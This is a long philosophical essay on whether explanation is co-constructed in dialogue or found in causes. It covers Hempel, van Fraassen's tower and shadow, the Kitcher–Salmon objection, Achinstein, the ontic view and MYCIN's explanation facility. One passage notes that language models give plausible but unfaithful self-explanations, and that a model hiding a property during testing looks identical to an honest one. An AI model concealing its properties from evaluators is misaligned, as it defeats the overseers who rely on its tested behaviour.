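# Is explanation reached between agents or found inside the thing explained?

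## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

"Explanation" means both the activity of making clear why something happened or how it works and the result of that activity. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree over where an explanation comes from. Some hold that two parties reach it together through questions, answers and corrections. Others hold that it lies inside the thing explained, in the causes of its behaviour, and that conversation only communicates it. The dispute is old in the philosophy of science and newer in research on artificial intelligence (AI), where programs now produce fluent descriptions of their own behaviour while their inner workings remain hard to understand.

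An ordinary example illustrates most of what the two sides argue about. A car keeps stalling at traffic lights, and the driver asks a mechanic why. The mechanic answers that the valve that lets air into the engine when it idles has gummed up, that cleaning it takes half an hour, and that until then a light touch on the accelerator will keep the engine running. The driver asks whether the car could also stall on the motorway. The mechanic says this fault wouldn't cause that, because at speed the engine gets its air another way.

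Later the mechanic's apprentice asks the same question and gets a different answer. When the accelerator is released, the throttle plate closes and nearly all the engine's air has to come through a narrow bypass. A small motor moves a valve in that bypass to keep the idling speed steady. Carbon had stuck the valve almost shut, so the engine ran short of air and stalled. The apprentice wants to know how to tell this from a fuel fault, so the mechanic unplugs the valve while the engine idles and explains that if the engine speed doesn't change, the valve is suspect.

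The mechanic is the *explainer* in both conversations. The driver and the apprentice are *explainees*, the people who want to understand. The stall is the *explanandum*, the thing to be explained, and what the mechanic offers to explain it is the *explanans*. Both Latin words entered the modern debate through a 1948 paper by the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, they used "explanandum" for the sentence describing the phenomenon and "explanans" for the sentences accounting for it. It usually makes no difference whether "explanandum" means the sentence or the stall itself.

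The *mechanism* is the throttle plate, the bypass, the valve and its motor, together with the causal steps by which they keep the engine turning or let it die. *Internals* is a broader term that covers the inner parts and states of a system, whether or not anyone has worked out what they do. The internals of a computer program are its rules, and those of a neural network are its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, the values it computes for each input.

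Each explainee leaves the garage with a *mental model*, a working picture of the car's behavior that they can use to predict it. In the driver's small model, the car stalls when it idles, and a touch on the pedal prevents this. The apprentice's model includes the car's parts and will carry over to other cars. Some cognitive scientists base their whole account of explanation on such models. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes one version, in which a mental model comes from a cluster of if-then rules and explaining starts when a prediction fails. For example, a system might classify something small and hopping in the yard as a squirrel. If the animal then flies, the system has to find out why.

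### The argument in four steps

The case for explanation as a joint achievement goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation answers a question.
2. Who asks, and what they already know, fixes which question it is.
3. Whether the answer worked shows only in what the asker can then say or do.
4. So explanation is something the two parties achieve in the exchange.

Few people will object to step 1. The philosopher Peter Achinstein defined explaining as one person's attempt to make another understand something by answering a question, and Bas van Fraassen based his theory of explanation on the logic of why-questions.

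Achinstein also has an everyday example for step 2, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Someone who asks why the power has gone out in the house wants it back on, so an answer from Maxwell's equations is wrong for that person even if it is correct. In *Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher Angela Potochnik makes the same point about science. Vampire bats that have hunted well regurgitate blood for those that have not. Explaining why they share food involves the evolution of cooperation, while explaining why they regurgitate blood involves their anatomy. Potochnik adds that even when two biologists both ask why the bats share selectively rather than not at all, a good answer for one may not answer the other, because one may want to know what natural selection favoured and the other how the habit passes from parent to offspring.

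A critic will say that these biologists are using the same words to ask two different questions, which Potochnik denies. The disagreement makes little difference to step 2, because on either view we have to know who is asking before we know what would count as an answer.

Step 3 needs more care because a nod is poor evidence of understanding. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a study of machine-generated explanations, cites work by Langer and colleagues in which people noticed when an explanation was missing but could be satisfied with a "placebic" one, which looks like a reason and carries no information. So the explainee's satisfaction cannot be the test. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) separates subjective from objective understanding, which is roughly the difference between feeling that one understands and being able to show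 it. The apprentice who finds the next stuck valve alone has shown understanding, while the driver who says "right, thanks" has not yet done so.

Step 4 does not follow from the other three steps, because step 3 is about where to look for evidence that an explanation has worked, while step 4 is about what an explanation *is*. A thermometer reading is likewise evidence of a fever, but it is not the fever itself.

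Defenders can narrow the gap by adding that the conversation produces the question as well as the answer. This is usually called *co-construction*, in which explainer and explainee build an explanation together, each adjusting to the other. According to *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, both parties keep changing the explanandum as they talk, contrary to the common assumption that the explainee arrives with a fixed gap in their knowledge. Something similar happened in the garage, where the driver came in asking about a stall at the lights and ended up asking about the motorway, a question that took shape only once the valve had come up. People often work out what they want to know through the explanation, and seldom know it at the start. Adding this makes the argument considerably stronger, but it leaves open whether what the mechanic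 said about the motorway is true.

### Three claims that go under the argument

People who say that explanation is a conversation may mean any of three things.

The mildest claim, the *communication claim*, is that a good explanation must fit the explainee's question and knowledge. A physicist may learn exactly why starlight bends near the sun from the field equations of general relativity, while a layperson may learn nothing from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article calls observations of this kind completely uncontroversial. Hempel accepted them, and so did Wesley Salmon, the best-known defender of the view that explanations cite causes. The article also warns that writers who put the audience first tend to argue as though this observation settled the matter in their favour. Philosophers still dispute whether, once the question is fully specified, the audience's interests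 *also* decide what explains what.

The *constitution claim* says that there is no explanation until an explainee has come to understand through the exchange. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) comes close to this claim, arguing that because explanation is a social process, the explainee decides whether an explanation is sound or sufficient. Letting the explainee decide sufficiency seems right, but letting them decide soundness seems too much, since the driver can judge whether they have heard enough but cannot judge, from the conversation alone, whether the valve was really stuck. Philosophers sympathetic to the communicative view tend not to go as far as the constitution claim. Potochnik requires only that something be "at least potentially" explained. Achinstein's definition depends on the explainer's attempt, so a mechanic has still explained the stall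 even if the apprentice was daydreaming.

The *substitution claim* is that dialogue and observed behaviour can replace inspecting a system's internals. It relies on *behavioural evidence*, which comes from what a system says and does, without access to what is inside it. The claim comes up mostly about AI, and it is hard to find anyone who makes it without reservation. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) come closest in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*. They describe interpretability, the degree to which people can make sense of a system, as a relational property "emerging through interaction", and they reject the assumption that one can understand behaviour fully from within. Yet they offer their approach as a complement to the study of internals. The substitution claim probably has more adherents in practice than in print, because asking a chatbot why it did something is much easier than taking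 a neural network apart.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. The communication claim is only about how to deliver an explanation. The constitution claim includes it, since an answer that does not fit the explainee will not produce understanding, and adds that an undelivered explanation is no explanation. The substitution claim adds that one can learn well enough by asking and watching whatever one would learn by looking inside. This is an empirical claim, so no definition of "explanation" can establish it. Even someone who fully accepts the constitution claim may think that the explainer should look inside the thing being explained before saying anything.

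One can therefore accept the communication claim and reject the substitution claim, as the mechanic does by inspecting the valve and then fitting every sentence to the listener. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, reports a two-stage account in which the explainer first works out the cause and then conveys it to someone. The communication claim is about the second stage. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want language models to teach people about the models through conversation, but suggest that methods which examine the model's internals may suit high-stakes uses better. In *GFGE* (2026), a framework for organising methods of explaining AI, a claim about a model's behaviour may likewise need causal evidence, and the person who receives it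 must still be able to follow it.

### The opposing view

On the opposing view, an event is explained by the causes that produced it, whether or not anyone asks, and an explanation is good to the extent that it represents those causes accurately. The philosopher Eric Hochstein illustrates this way of talking with a car crash in which the car's speed and cut brake line explain why it went into the storefront. They would explain this even if the street were empty. Salmon wrote of such explanations that "they exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them".

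The best argument for this view is in Craver's *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (2014). He imagines Jon, who lectures on the action potential, the electrical pulse by which nerve cells signal. Jon might teach his students that black holes inside the cell produce it, and they might follow him and repeat this in the exam. Or he might give an accurate lecture that leaves them lost. Whether a lecture communicates successfully is therefore separate from whether its explanation is true. Craver allows for questions about how to organise a lecture, but he puts them "downstream" of the question of what explains what.

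The black-hole lecture is awkward for the constitution claim. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that the students never understood the action potential, only Jon's story about it. But this reply weakens the claim, because if real understanding requires the story to be true, then whether the exchange achieved anything depends on the nerve cell, which is outside the classroom.

Wright and van Eck (2018) attack Craver's side on a different point. In *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, they argue that explanations are representations that aim at knowledge. On their view, things in the world cannot be explanations, because a stuck valve is neither right nor wrong about anything. This is persuasive as a point about the word "explanation", but it changes very little in the mechanic's case, because the mechanic's statement that the valve was stuck still has to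 match the valve. Potochnik also grants that an explanation must reflect what is responsible for the phenomenon. The objection doesn't help the constitution claim either, since a correct diagnosis in a notebook that nobody has opened is also a representation.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations, and why the stakes matter

A *faithful* explanation states the causes or steps that actually produced the behaviour, while a merely plausible one fits what the explainee already knows and sounds right. The same words can be faithful in one case and merely plausible in another. Suppose the mechanic had relied only on the driver's story, and the real fault was a sensor that times the engine's sparks and cuts out when it gets hot. The explanation about the gummed valve would have been just as clear, and a short test drive with a cold engine would have gone well. The driver would have left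 satisfied, able to repeat the explanation and act on it, but wrong about the motorway, where a hot sensor can stop the engine at speed.

Language models make this easier to get wrong because they produce plausible explanations on request. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that these explanations need not reflect the computations behind the output. It adds that when a user's follow-up questions become part of the procedure, the result depends on the path the conversation took, which makes it hard for anyone else to reproduce. So the mutual adjustment that defenders of co-construction value also makes the outcome harder to check. Adding detail does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that detailed explanations can inflate users' confidence.

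When little is at stake, people can correct a mistaken explanation by talking again. If the car stalls again, the driver goes back and the mechanic looks further. With higher stakes, the first clear sign of a mistake may be the accident, so people need to know beforehand how the thing will behave under conditions nobody has tried yet. Deception makes this harder, because a model that hides a property under testing leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had it, as Seth and Sankarapu (2026) observe in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They still think behavioural evidence is often adequate where the consequences are moderate.

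Looking inside a large neural network is also difficult, because nobody has a list of its parts. The mechanic already knows what an air valve is for, but researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who try to explain a network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it, have to identify the parts as they go.

The first of the nine cases is a philosopher's story about a tower and its shadow, which concerns the nature of explanation. The next three are a medical expert system, people explaining a board game, and shoppers accounting for their choices. Errors have more serious consequences in the fifth and sixth, which are credit decisions and a pneumonia model. The last three, AlphaZero's chess, a language model's arithmetic and the search for a hidden objective, lead to the topic of assuring AI systems.

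## The tower and its shadow: does the question decide what explains?

In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim tried to define scientific explanation without mentioning anyone who asks for one. On their account, an explanation is a deduction in which the explanandum follows logically from the explanans. Every sentence in the explanans must be true, and at least one must be a law of nature that the deduction needs. This is called the *deductive-nomological model*, after the Greek word for law. For example, when a gas is heated under constant pressure and expands, the law that all gases do this, together with the fact of the heating, explains the expansion. Hempel contrasts this with a school board whose members all happen to be bald, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. The generalisation about the board may be just as true, but it isn't a law, so it doesn't explain why any member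 is bald.

Hempel held that such a deduction helps us understand the event by showing that it "was to be expected". He knew that people leave out steps and adapt what they say to the listener, but he wanted a concept of explanation that didn't depend on these habits. Faye (2019), in *The Pragmatic-Rhetorical Theory of Explanation*, quotes him comparing it to mathematical proof, which holds or fails regardless of who reads it. If he had found such a concept, the communication claim would have been the strongest claim anyone could make for the audience's role.

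### A deduction that runs both ways

Take a tower 175 feet high on level ground, with the sun 20 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the tower, its shadow and the ray that grazes the top form a right-angled triangle, in which

tan(angle of the sun) = height of tower ÷ length of shadow

The tangent of 20 degrees is about 0.364. Someone who knows the tower's height can work out that the shadow is 175 ÷ 0.364, or about 481 feet long. This derivation meets all of Hempel's conditions and seems to explain the shadow's length.

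Suppose someone can measure the shadow and the sun's angle but can't see the tower. They multiply 481 by 0.364 and get 175 feet. The premises are true, the law of optics is as necessary as before, and the conclusion follows just as strictly. Yet hardly anyone would say that the tower is 175 feet high *because* its shadow is 481 feet long. We can also deduce the sun's angle from the tower's height and shadow, but the tower doesn't determine where the sun is.

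Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, credits Sylvain Bromberger with pressing this problem of *asymmetry* in the 1960s. The problem also arises in physics. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, gives van Fraassen's example of the redshift, the stretching of light from distant sources. Relative to the theory, the universe is expanding if and only if such light shows a redshift, so one can deduce either from the other. But the expansion explains the redshift, not the other way around.

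The natural diagnosis is that the tower causes the shadow by blocking the light, while the shadow does nothing to the tower. Hempel couldn't simply say this, because he hoped to account for causes in terms of laws, and the law of optics works equally well in both directions. Van Fraassen proposed instead that the direction of explanation comes from the people who ask.

### Tea on the terrace

*The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) begins with a story. The narrator is having tea with an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the shadow of a tower comes within a yard of the narrator's chair. He complains, "Why must that tower have such a long shadow?" The Chevalier takes this as a real question. He says he built the tower in 1930 on the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. Given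 that height, he explains, the shadow's length follows from the sun's course, the straightness of light and the laws of trigonometry.

Late that evening a housemaid gives the narrator a different account, in which the tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved to madness. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. The housemaid then fades through the wall, which may hint that she is a ghost who knows the story first-hand.

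The Chevalier explains the shadow by the height of the tower, and the maid explains the height by the shadow. Van Fraassen concludes that the direction of explanation depends on context, and that a change of context can sometimes reverse it.

### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

The story illustrates a formal theory in which an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts. The *topic* is the fact the questioner wants explained, for instance that a conductor in a power station has warped.

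The *contrast class* is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, including the topic. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean why this one warped and that one didn't, or why it warped when it could have kept its shape. Speakers often leave the contrast unstated, so a listener can answer a different question from the one intended. Kitcher mentions Willie Sutton, who told a priest that he robbed banks because that is where the money is. This is a good answer to "why banks rather than other places?", but the priest presumably wanted to know why Sutton robbed anything at all.

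The *relevance relation* determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. Someone asking why the conductor is warped may want to know what events led to the warping, such as moisture in a switch. If they already know those, they may want to know the standing conditions that let such events have this effect, such as a magnetic field of a certain strength. Or they may think the warped shape is there for a purpose and want to know what it does in the station.

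In symbols, a why-question is the triple Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩, where P is the topic, X the contrast class and R the relevance relation. A *direct answer* has the form

P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A

Here P and A must be true, all the other members of X must be false, and A must bear the relation R to the pair ⟨P, X⟩. Van Fraassen says that "because" signals only that A is relevant to the question, not that A brought P about. He imagines someone asking why he got up at seven. If they want to know what led up to it, he can answer that the milkman's clatter woke him. If they want a motive, the clatter isn't relevant, and he would say that he had no real reason and got up from habit.

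Some questions deserve no answer because they do not *arise*. Whether a question arises depends on K, the theories and facts that people accept in the context. K must imply that P is true and the rest of X is false, and must not imply that no relevant answer is true. This condition handles an example that had been a problem for Hempel. Paresis is a disease that strikes only people with untreated syphilis, and only a few of them. If we ask why John got it when his brothers did not, the answer is that he alone had syphilis. If we ask why he got it when most other people with untreated syphilis did not, Cani explains that van Fraassen would reject the question, because K implies that it has no answer. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon attacks most of the theory but finds no fault with this part.

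Two of the three things van Fraassen uses to judge how good an answer is are how probable A is, given K, and how far A *favours* the topic over its rivals. To judge the second, we have to set aside our knowledge that P happened, because otherwise P already has probability 1 and nothing can favour it further. We then compare the odds with and without A. An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. Suppose that the topic and two rivals start at 30 per cent each, with ten others at 1 per cent each. If A lowers the topic to 25 per cent and spreads the rest evenly over the twelve rivals, each rival ends up at about 6 per cent, so the topic is less probable than before but now well ahead of every rival.

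Finally, we compare A with other possible answers, since one may make another irrelevant. Consider a university that admits a smaller share of women than of men. "Janet is a woman" then looks like a reason Janet didn't get in. But if each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women tend to apply to departments that reject most applicants, the relevant fact is that Janet applied to history. Once we know this, we learn nothing more about her chances from her sex. In the jargon, the department *screens off* her sex.

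Van Fraassen admits that he trusts these rules less than the rest of the theory. He has no formula for weighing them against each other, and says that neither he nor his rivals can say much about which knowledge to set aside.

### Does the shadow explain the tower?

In the housemaid's account, the topic is the height of the tower, the contrast class is the other heights it might have had, and the relevance relation is something like purpose. "Because its shadow would reach the terrace" is then a direct answer, so the theory works as intended in this case.

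But the shadow itself doesn't seem to explain the tower's height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the obvious response that the Chevalier's *desire* for such a shadow explains it. If clouds had covered the setting sun every evening since 1930, no shadow would have reached the terrace, yet the tower would still be 175 feet high, and for the same reason. The maid's account also fits this reading, since the vow she reports came before the tower.

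Kitcher makes the point more exactly. A full answer would derive the height from the builder's plans, the effectiveness of those plans and the stability of the building. Mentioning the shadow gives the listener information about the plans. It doesn't solve the original puzzle of why a 481-foot shadow and the laws of optics, without the Chevalier, fail to explain the height. Cani, who defends van Fraassen, concedes that van Fraassen didn't solve the problem in that form and says that he reinterpreted it. The concession is significant because the reversal in the story was supposed to show that the direction of explanation comes from context and not from causes.

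The story contains a second difficulty, which has less to do with direction. If we ask the Chevalier and the maid why the tower is 175 feet high, both will answer with a purpose. They disagree even though the topic, the alternatives and the kind of reason are all the same. Which of them is right depends on what the Chevalier had in mind when he built the tower. Van Fraassen can accept this, since he requires A to be true. But then context settles only what is being asked, and anyone who argued about the tower would be arguing about which answer is true.

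### How any truth can explain any other

The best-known objection to the theory came in 1987 from Kitcher and Salmon, in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, and concerns the relevance relation R. In logic a relation is a set of ordered pairs. "Taller than", for example, is the set of all pairs whose first member is taller than the second. Any set of pairs will do, even a set with one pair in it, and the formal theory puts no limit on which relation may serve as R. Kitcher's construction then goes like this:

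1. Take any two truths. Let B be "the tower's shadow is 481 feet long" and let A be "Caesar died on the Ides of March".
2. Let the contrast class be X = {B, not-B}. B is true and not-B is false, as a why-question requires.
3. Let R = {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩}. This relation holds between A and the pair ⟨B, X⟩, and between nothing else.
4. A is true and bears R to ⟨B, X⟩. So "the shadow is 481 feet long because Caesar died on the Ides of March" is a direct answer to the question ⟨B, X, R⟩. It is also the only one.

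The objectors' own example is the death of John F. Kennedy. The topic, P, is that he died on 22 November 1963. The contrast class, X, contains his dying on each other day of 1963 and his surviving the year. The relevance relation, R, is astral influence, and A is a true description of where the sun, moon, planets and stars stood when he was born. To build R by hand, one again lets it contain only the pair ⟨A, ⟨P, X⟩⟩.

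Salmon then grades the answer by van Fraassen's rules and finds that it gets top marks on all of them. Astronomical records make A practically certain. The astrologer knows the date of death in advance, so with a little ingenuity he can construct a derivation on which the stars made that day certain, or at least far more likely than any other. And according to astrology, nothing else could favour the topic more or make the stars irrelevant.

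The grading is less convincing than the construction. Caesar's death is formally an answer, but surely a bad one, because it doesn't shift the odds on the length of any shadow. The astrologer's derivation does shift the odds, but only for someone who already counts astrology among the theories used to work them out. Salmon replies that the joint paper proves that any truth can be an indispensable part of a top-scoring explanation of any other. He adds that if the probabilities are personal degrees of belief, as van Fraassen seems to prefer, a sincere believer in astrology will revise them.

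Salmon considers requiring R to be a *genuine* relevance relation, but this leads back to the old problems. Logical deducibility isn't enough, as the bald school board example shows, and the tower example shows that deducibility from laws isn't enough either. If relevance instead means raising the probability of the topic, we have to decide what knowledge to set aside, a question Hempel also struggled with.

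Kitcher and Salmon therefore offer van Fraassen a dilemma. If he sets no limits on R, "anything goes", but if he sets limits that work, he must accept that some theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observed phenomena. The second option is particularly unwelcome to him because he holds that science aims only at theories that fit what we can observe, and that a theory's power to explain is no extra reason to believe in its unobservable entities.

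### Does accepted science supply the limit?

Several philosophers have replied that this misreads van Fraassen. Following Alan Richardson, Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, point to a sentence in his book: "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". On their reading, accepted science first determines which factors are candidates, and the questioner's interests then determine which of these are relevant. Astrology isn't accepted science, so the question about Kennedy and the stars should be rejected, and it makes no sense to grade answers to it. Cani deals with the one-pair relation in the same way, since accepted science contains no such relation.

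Lloyd and Anderson illustrate this with a study in which only one subject developed lung cancer. Bill asks what in the subjects' smoking histories explains the difference. Jane, whose biomedical theory counts smoking as relevant, answers that the person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick firmly believes that smoking has nothing to do with it. If he got this belief from a tarot reader, he can't dismiss Bill's question and can at most say that he doesn't know the answer. But if he holds a *scientific* theory that counts smoking as irrelevant, he may reject the question.

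The larger argument is that the critics are in the same position. Kitcher and Salmon appeal to twentieth-century science when they dismiss astral influence, because they have nothing else to appeal to. According to Lloyd and Anderson, a stronger notion of objectivity would not change how anyone accepts, gives or grades explanations.

This seems to answer the charge that van Fraassen must accept astrological explanations today. Salmon is right that the restriction appears only in van Fraassen's informal remarks and not in the definitions, but one could easily add it. The repair still leaves a problem. Cani says that in a context where people did accept an astrological theory, astral explanations would present no difficulty, but most of us would want to say that those people were wrong about Kennedy. They would be right that he died on that day and no other, and right about where the planets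 were. Their mistake would be to say that he died then because of the planets, and van Fraassen's account of "because" leaves almost nothing for them to be wrong about. Lloyd and Anderson can answer that we can only judge from our own background theories. This is true, but scientists who overturn an explanation normally say that it was wrong all along, which is hard to make sense of if being accepted at the time was enough.

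The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a milder complaint. Once accepted science does the limiting, a scientific explanation is any explanation that uses accepted claims and an approved relevance relation, which is "rather deflationary". It gives no help where scientists agree that a model is true and argue about whether it explains anything. The entry also gives van Fraassen's best defence, that perhaps nobody can do better. And standards of relevance do change. Cani recalls that Newton's contemporaries thought his theory incomplete because it gave no cause of gravity, and that physicists later stopped asking for one. (One could also say that they stopped too soon, given what Einstein went on to do.)

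The dispute is at best a draw for van Fraassen's account as a general theory of explanation. Even if his defenders are entirely right, science limits which factors can be relevant, and scientists got their results by investigating things. The person asking the question can choose among those factors but can't make a factor relevant.

### Explaining as an act

Achinstein took the act of explaining as basic. As Salmon summarises his theory, explaining is like warning or promising, something people do by uttering words with a certain intention. A doctor who says of John "he drank too much last night" may be explaining why John feels ill, while John's wife may use the same words to tell him off. Because the same words can be used for different acts, Achinstein treats an explanation as a pair of a proposition and the act of explaining.

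The speaker must try to make something understandable and believe that the words express a correct answer. Understanding why Nero fiddled, for instance, means knowing that "the reason Nero fiddled is that he was happy" is the correct answer. Achinstein also distinguishes correct explanations from good ones, because a correct explanation can be useless to the people who hear it. A good one follows instructions that suit them, such as "name the cause" or "describe the microscopic structure". Instructions suit an audience that doesn't yet understand the matter in that way, but could, wants to, and would benefit from doing so. He argues from historical cases that no single set of instructions suits all of science. This is probably the most careful version of the communication claim.

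Salmon objects that Achinstein's theory begs the question because it assumes the notion of a correct answer without explaining it. Nero's happiness and Caesar's murder are both facts, but only the first is the reason Nero fiddled, and the theory doesn't say what connection makes it the reason. Hempel at least tried to say what the connection must be. Achinstein anticipated this objection and replied to it, but he didn't convince Salmon. The objection is serious if the theory is meant as an account of what explains what, and less serious if it is only about what people do when they explain.

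Gaszczyk, in *Helping others to understand*, objects that Achinstein demands too much. Experts who explain their field to children simplify, and sometimes say things they believe to be false, yet the children still seem to understand something. Gaszczyk also imagines Stella, a creationist who is an expert on evolutionary theory. She thinks the theory is false, but she teaches it accurately because that is her job. She intends her students to understand evolution, and they do. If explainers must believe that what they say is correct, as Achinstein requires, Stella hasn't explained evolution, which seems wrong.

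Stella's case is also awkward for anyone who thinks an explanation's success depends mainly on the speaker's state of mind. Her lectures work as well as a believer's would because they have the same accurate content. Gaszczyk concludes instead that a proper explanation may be false and still give real understanding. This is plausible enough for the children. But we then need a way to tell a useful simplification from Craver's lecture on black holes inside nerve cells, and it is hard to see how to do this without knowing about nerve cells.

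### The causes themselves

Salmon and Craver treat the act of explaining as secondary to the things that explain. Salmon took this view from the philosopher Alberto Coffa and calls it the *ontic* conception. On this view, to explain is "to open the black boxes nature presents to us". Wright and van Eck quote Craver as saying that ontic explanations "are not texts; they are full-bodied things". Hochstein notes that Craver also recognises uses of "explanation" for an act of communication, a text and an act of thought. But Craver holds that a text conveys explanatory information only when it describes the structures that do the explaining.

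On this view, the tower explains the shadow because it blocks the light, while the shadow does nothing to hold up the tower. The view also allows explanations of unlikely events. Hempel required an explanation to make the event highly probable, which rules out explaining an atom's decay at an improbable moment. For Salmon, it is enough to get the objective probabilities right, whether high or low.

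Salmon also describes a real accident that shows the appeal of the view. A DC-9 airliner crashed while taking off from Denver in a snowstorm and flipped onto its back. News reports mentioned two possible causes. Turbulence from another plane's wingtips might have rolled it over, or, if a survivor was right that the last two rounds of de-icing had covered only one wing, ice on the other might have made the lift uneven. Salmon says both are satisfactory answers to how the plane could *possibly* have flipped, but when he wrote, he didn't know why it did. More discussion could make each explanation clearer, but choosing between them takes evidence from the crash.

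The usual reply is that a cause doesn't become an answer until someone selects and describes it. In an old example that Cani recounts, a driver dies in a crash. A doctor attributes the death to a haemorrhage, a patrolman to negligent driving and a mechanic to a fault in the car. All three belong to the causal structure, along with the road and the oxygen in the engine, and the structure alone doesn't determine which one to cite. Bokulich, in *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016), argues that scientists explain, in the first instance, a particular representation of a phenomenon made within some research programme, and not the phenomenon itself. Faye borrows a case from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in which physicists have six ways of treating the broadening of an atom's spectral lines, with three different equations, and choose whichever suits the problem. But Faye also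 says that the causal explanation stays the same throughout, which gives some support to the view that explanation is found inside the thing explained.

It is still unsettled whether the word "explanation" belongs to the causes or to the descriptions of them. In *Re-re-reconciling the epistemic and ontic views of explanation*, Sheredos replies to Wright and van Eck that each of their three arguments against the ontic view assumes what it sets out to prove. Either way, the reply about selection correctly shows that people choose among causes, but not that they can choose something that wasn't a cause. The doctor's answer fails if there was no haemorrhage, however well it suits the person asking.

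The philosopher Peter Railton suggested a way to combine the two views, which Salmon later adopted. He proposed an ideal text that contains everything relevant to an event. What belongs in the text is objective, and the context decides which part of it to present. Lloyd and Anderson point out that we know this text only through current science. They mean this to support van Fraassen, but it also means that conversation alone can't tell us what the text contains.

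### What is left of the three claims

According to Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, a thoroughly pragmatic theory must hold that explanations depend on context in a way we can't remove by making the context explicit. With the tower, we can make the context explicit by stating that we want to know the builder's purpose in choosing 175 feet rather than some other height. We then still have to find out what his purpose was, but the answer doesn't depend on who is asking or what they already know.

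So the communication claim still holds, in a slightly stronger form than Hempel would have given it. A true statement of the wrong kind suits the explainee badly and also fails to answer the question, as Sutton's reply to the priest did.

Van Fraassen's theory supports the constitution claim no more than Achinstein's does. Van Fraassen treats questions and answers as abstract things, so an answer can be the right one in a context even if nobody there has thought of it.

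None of these theories was about the substitution claim, and they can't refute it because it is empirical. But the narrator of the story is roughly in the position the claim describes. He asks two people about the tower and gets two fluent answers, both of which fit everything he has seen, including the shadow on the terrace. He believes the second and leaves early the next morning without checking either.

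## MYCIN: an expert system with readable rules and poor explanations

A physician using MYCIN in the 1970s was in a better position than the narrator on the terrace, because the program showed the steps of its reasoning on request.

MYCIN was an *expert system*, a program that gives advice by applying knowledge its builders have collected from human specialists. Researchers at Stanford University built it to help physicians identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose drugs to treat it. It stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules. One rule was that if an organism is round and Gram-negative (it doesn't keep the dye in a standard laboratory stain), there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN did well in several formal evaluations. Its designers thought that physicians wouldn't accept good advice without reasonable explanations.

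The program worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that drew conclusions about identity and tried to establish their conditions, which could mean trying further rules. Some conditions, such as the result of a stain, had no rules to establish them, so it asked the physician. It recorded these steps as a tree of goals, and the physician could move up the tree by typing WHY and down it by typing HOW.

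*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN answers that this will help determine the organism's category. MYCIN adds that it has already established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the family that includes *E. coli*. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN replies that the category will help identify the organism and gives the rule that does this. The physician then asks HOW MYCIN established the point about oxygen, and it gives the number of another rule and its certainty figures. When the physician asks the same question about the Gram stain, MYCIN replies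 "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

These answers are faithful in the strict sense, because MYCIN generated them from the rules it was using, translating each rule into English piece by piece. Even "You said so" is useful, since a physician who typed in the wrong result can find the mistake.

But MYCIN always took WHY to ask which rule needed the information and what that rule would conclude (Clancey, 1982, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*). Randall Davis, who wrote this part of MYCIN, knew that the program couldn't answer WHY in any other sense. In van Fraassen's terms, every WHY question had the same relevance relation.

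### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the project in January 1975. By April he had written an essay asking why one short rule was so difficult to understand. The rule was that MYCIN should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight years old. In Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, which gives the age as seven, he recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

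MYCIN couldn't tell him. It could show that it had used the rule and that the patient was six, and there the trace ended. The missing reason goes like this:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. Through a kind of chemical binding called chelation, the drug settles in the child's growing bones.
3. The child's permanent teeth turn dark.
4. This is an undesirable change in the body.
5. So physicians should not give the drug to young children.

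The rule skips the steps between the first line and the last. The chain could also be extended by asking how chelation works and which molecules take part, and Clancey remarks that this soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied well before that, and they don't ask why black teeth are undesirable. How many steps to include depends on what the explainee already knows and how deep an understanding they need. Clancey, an engineer, had therefore arrived at the communication claim by studying a computer program.

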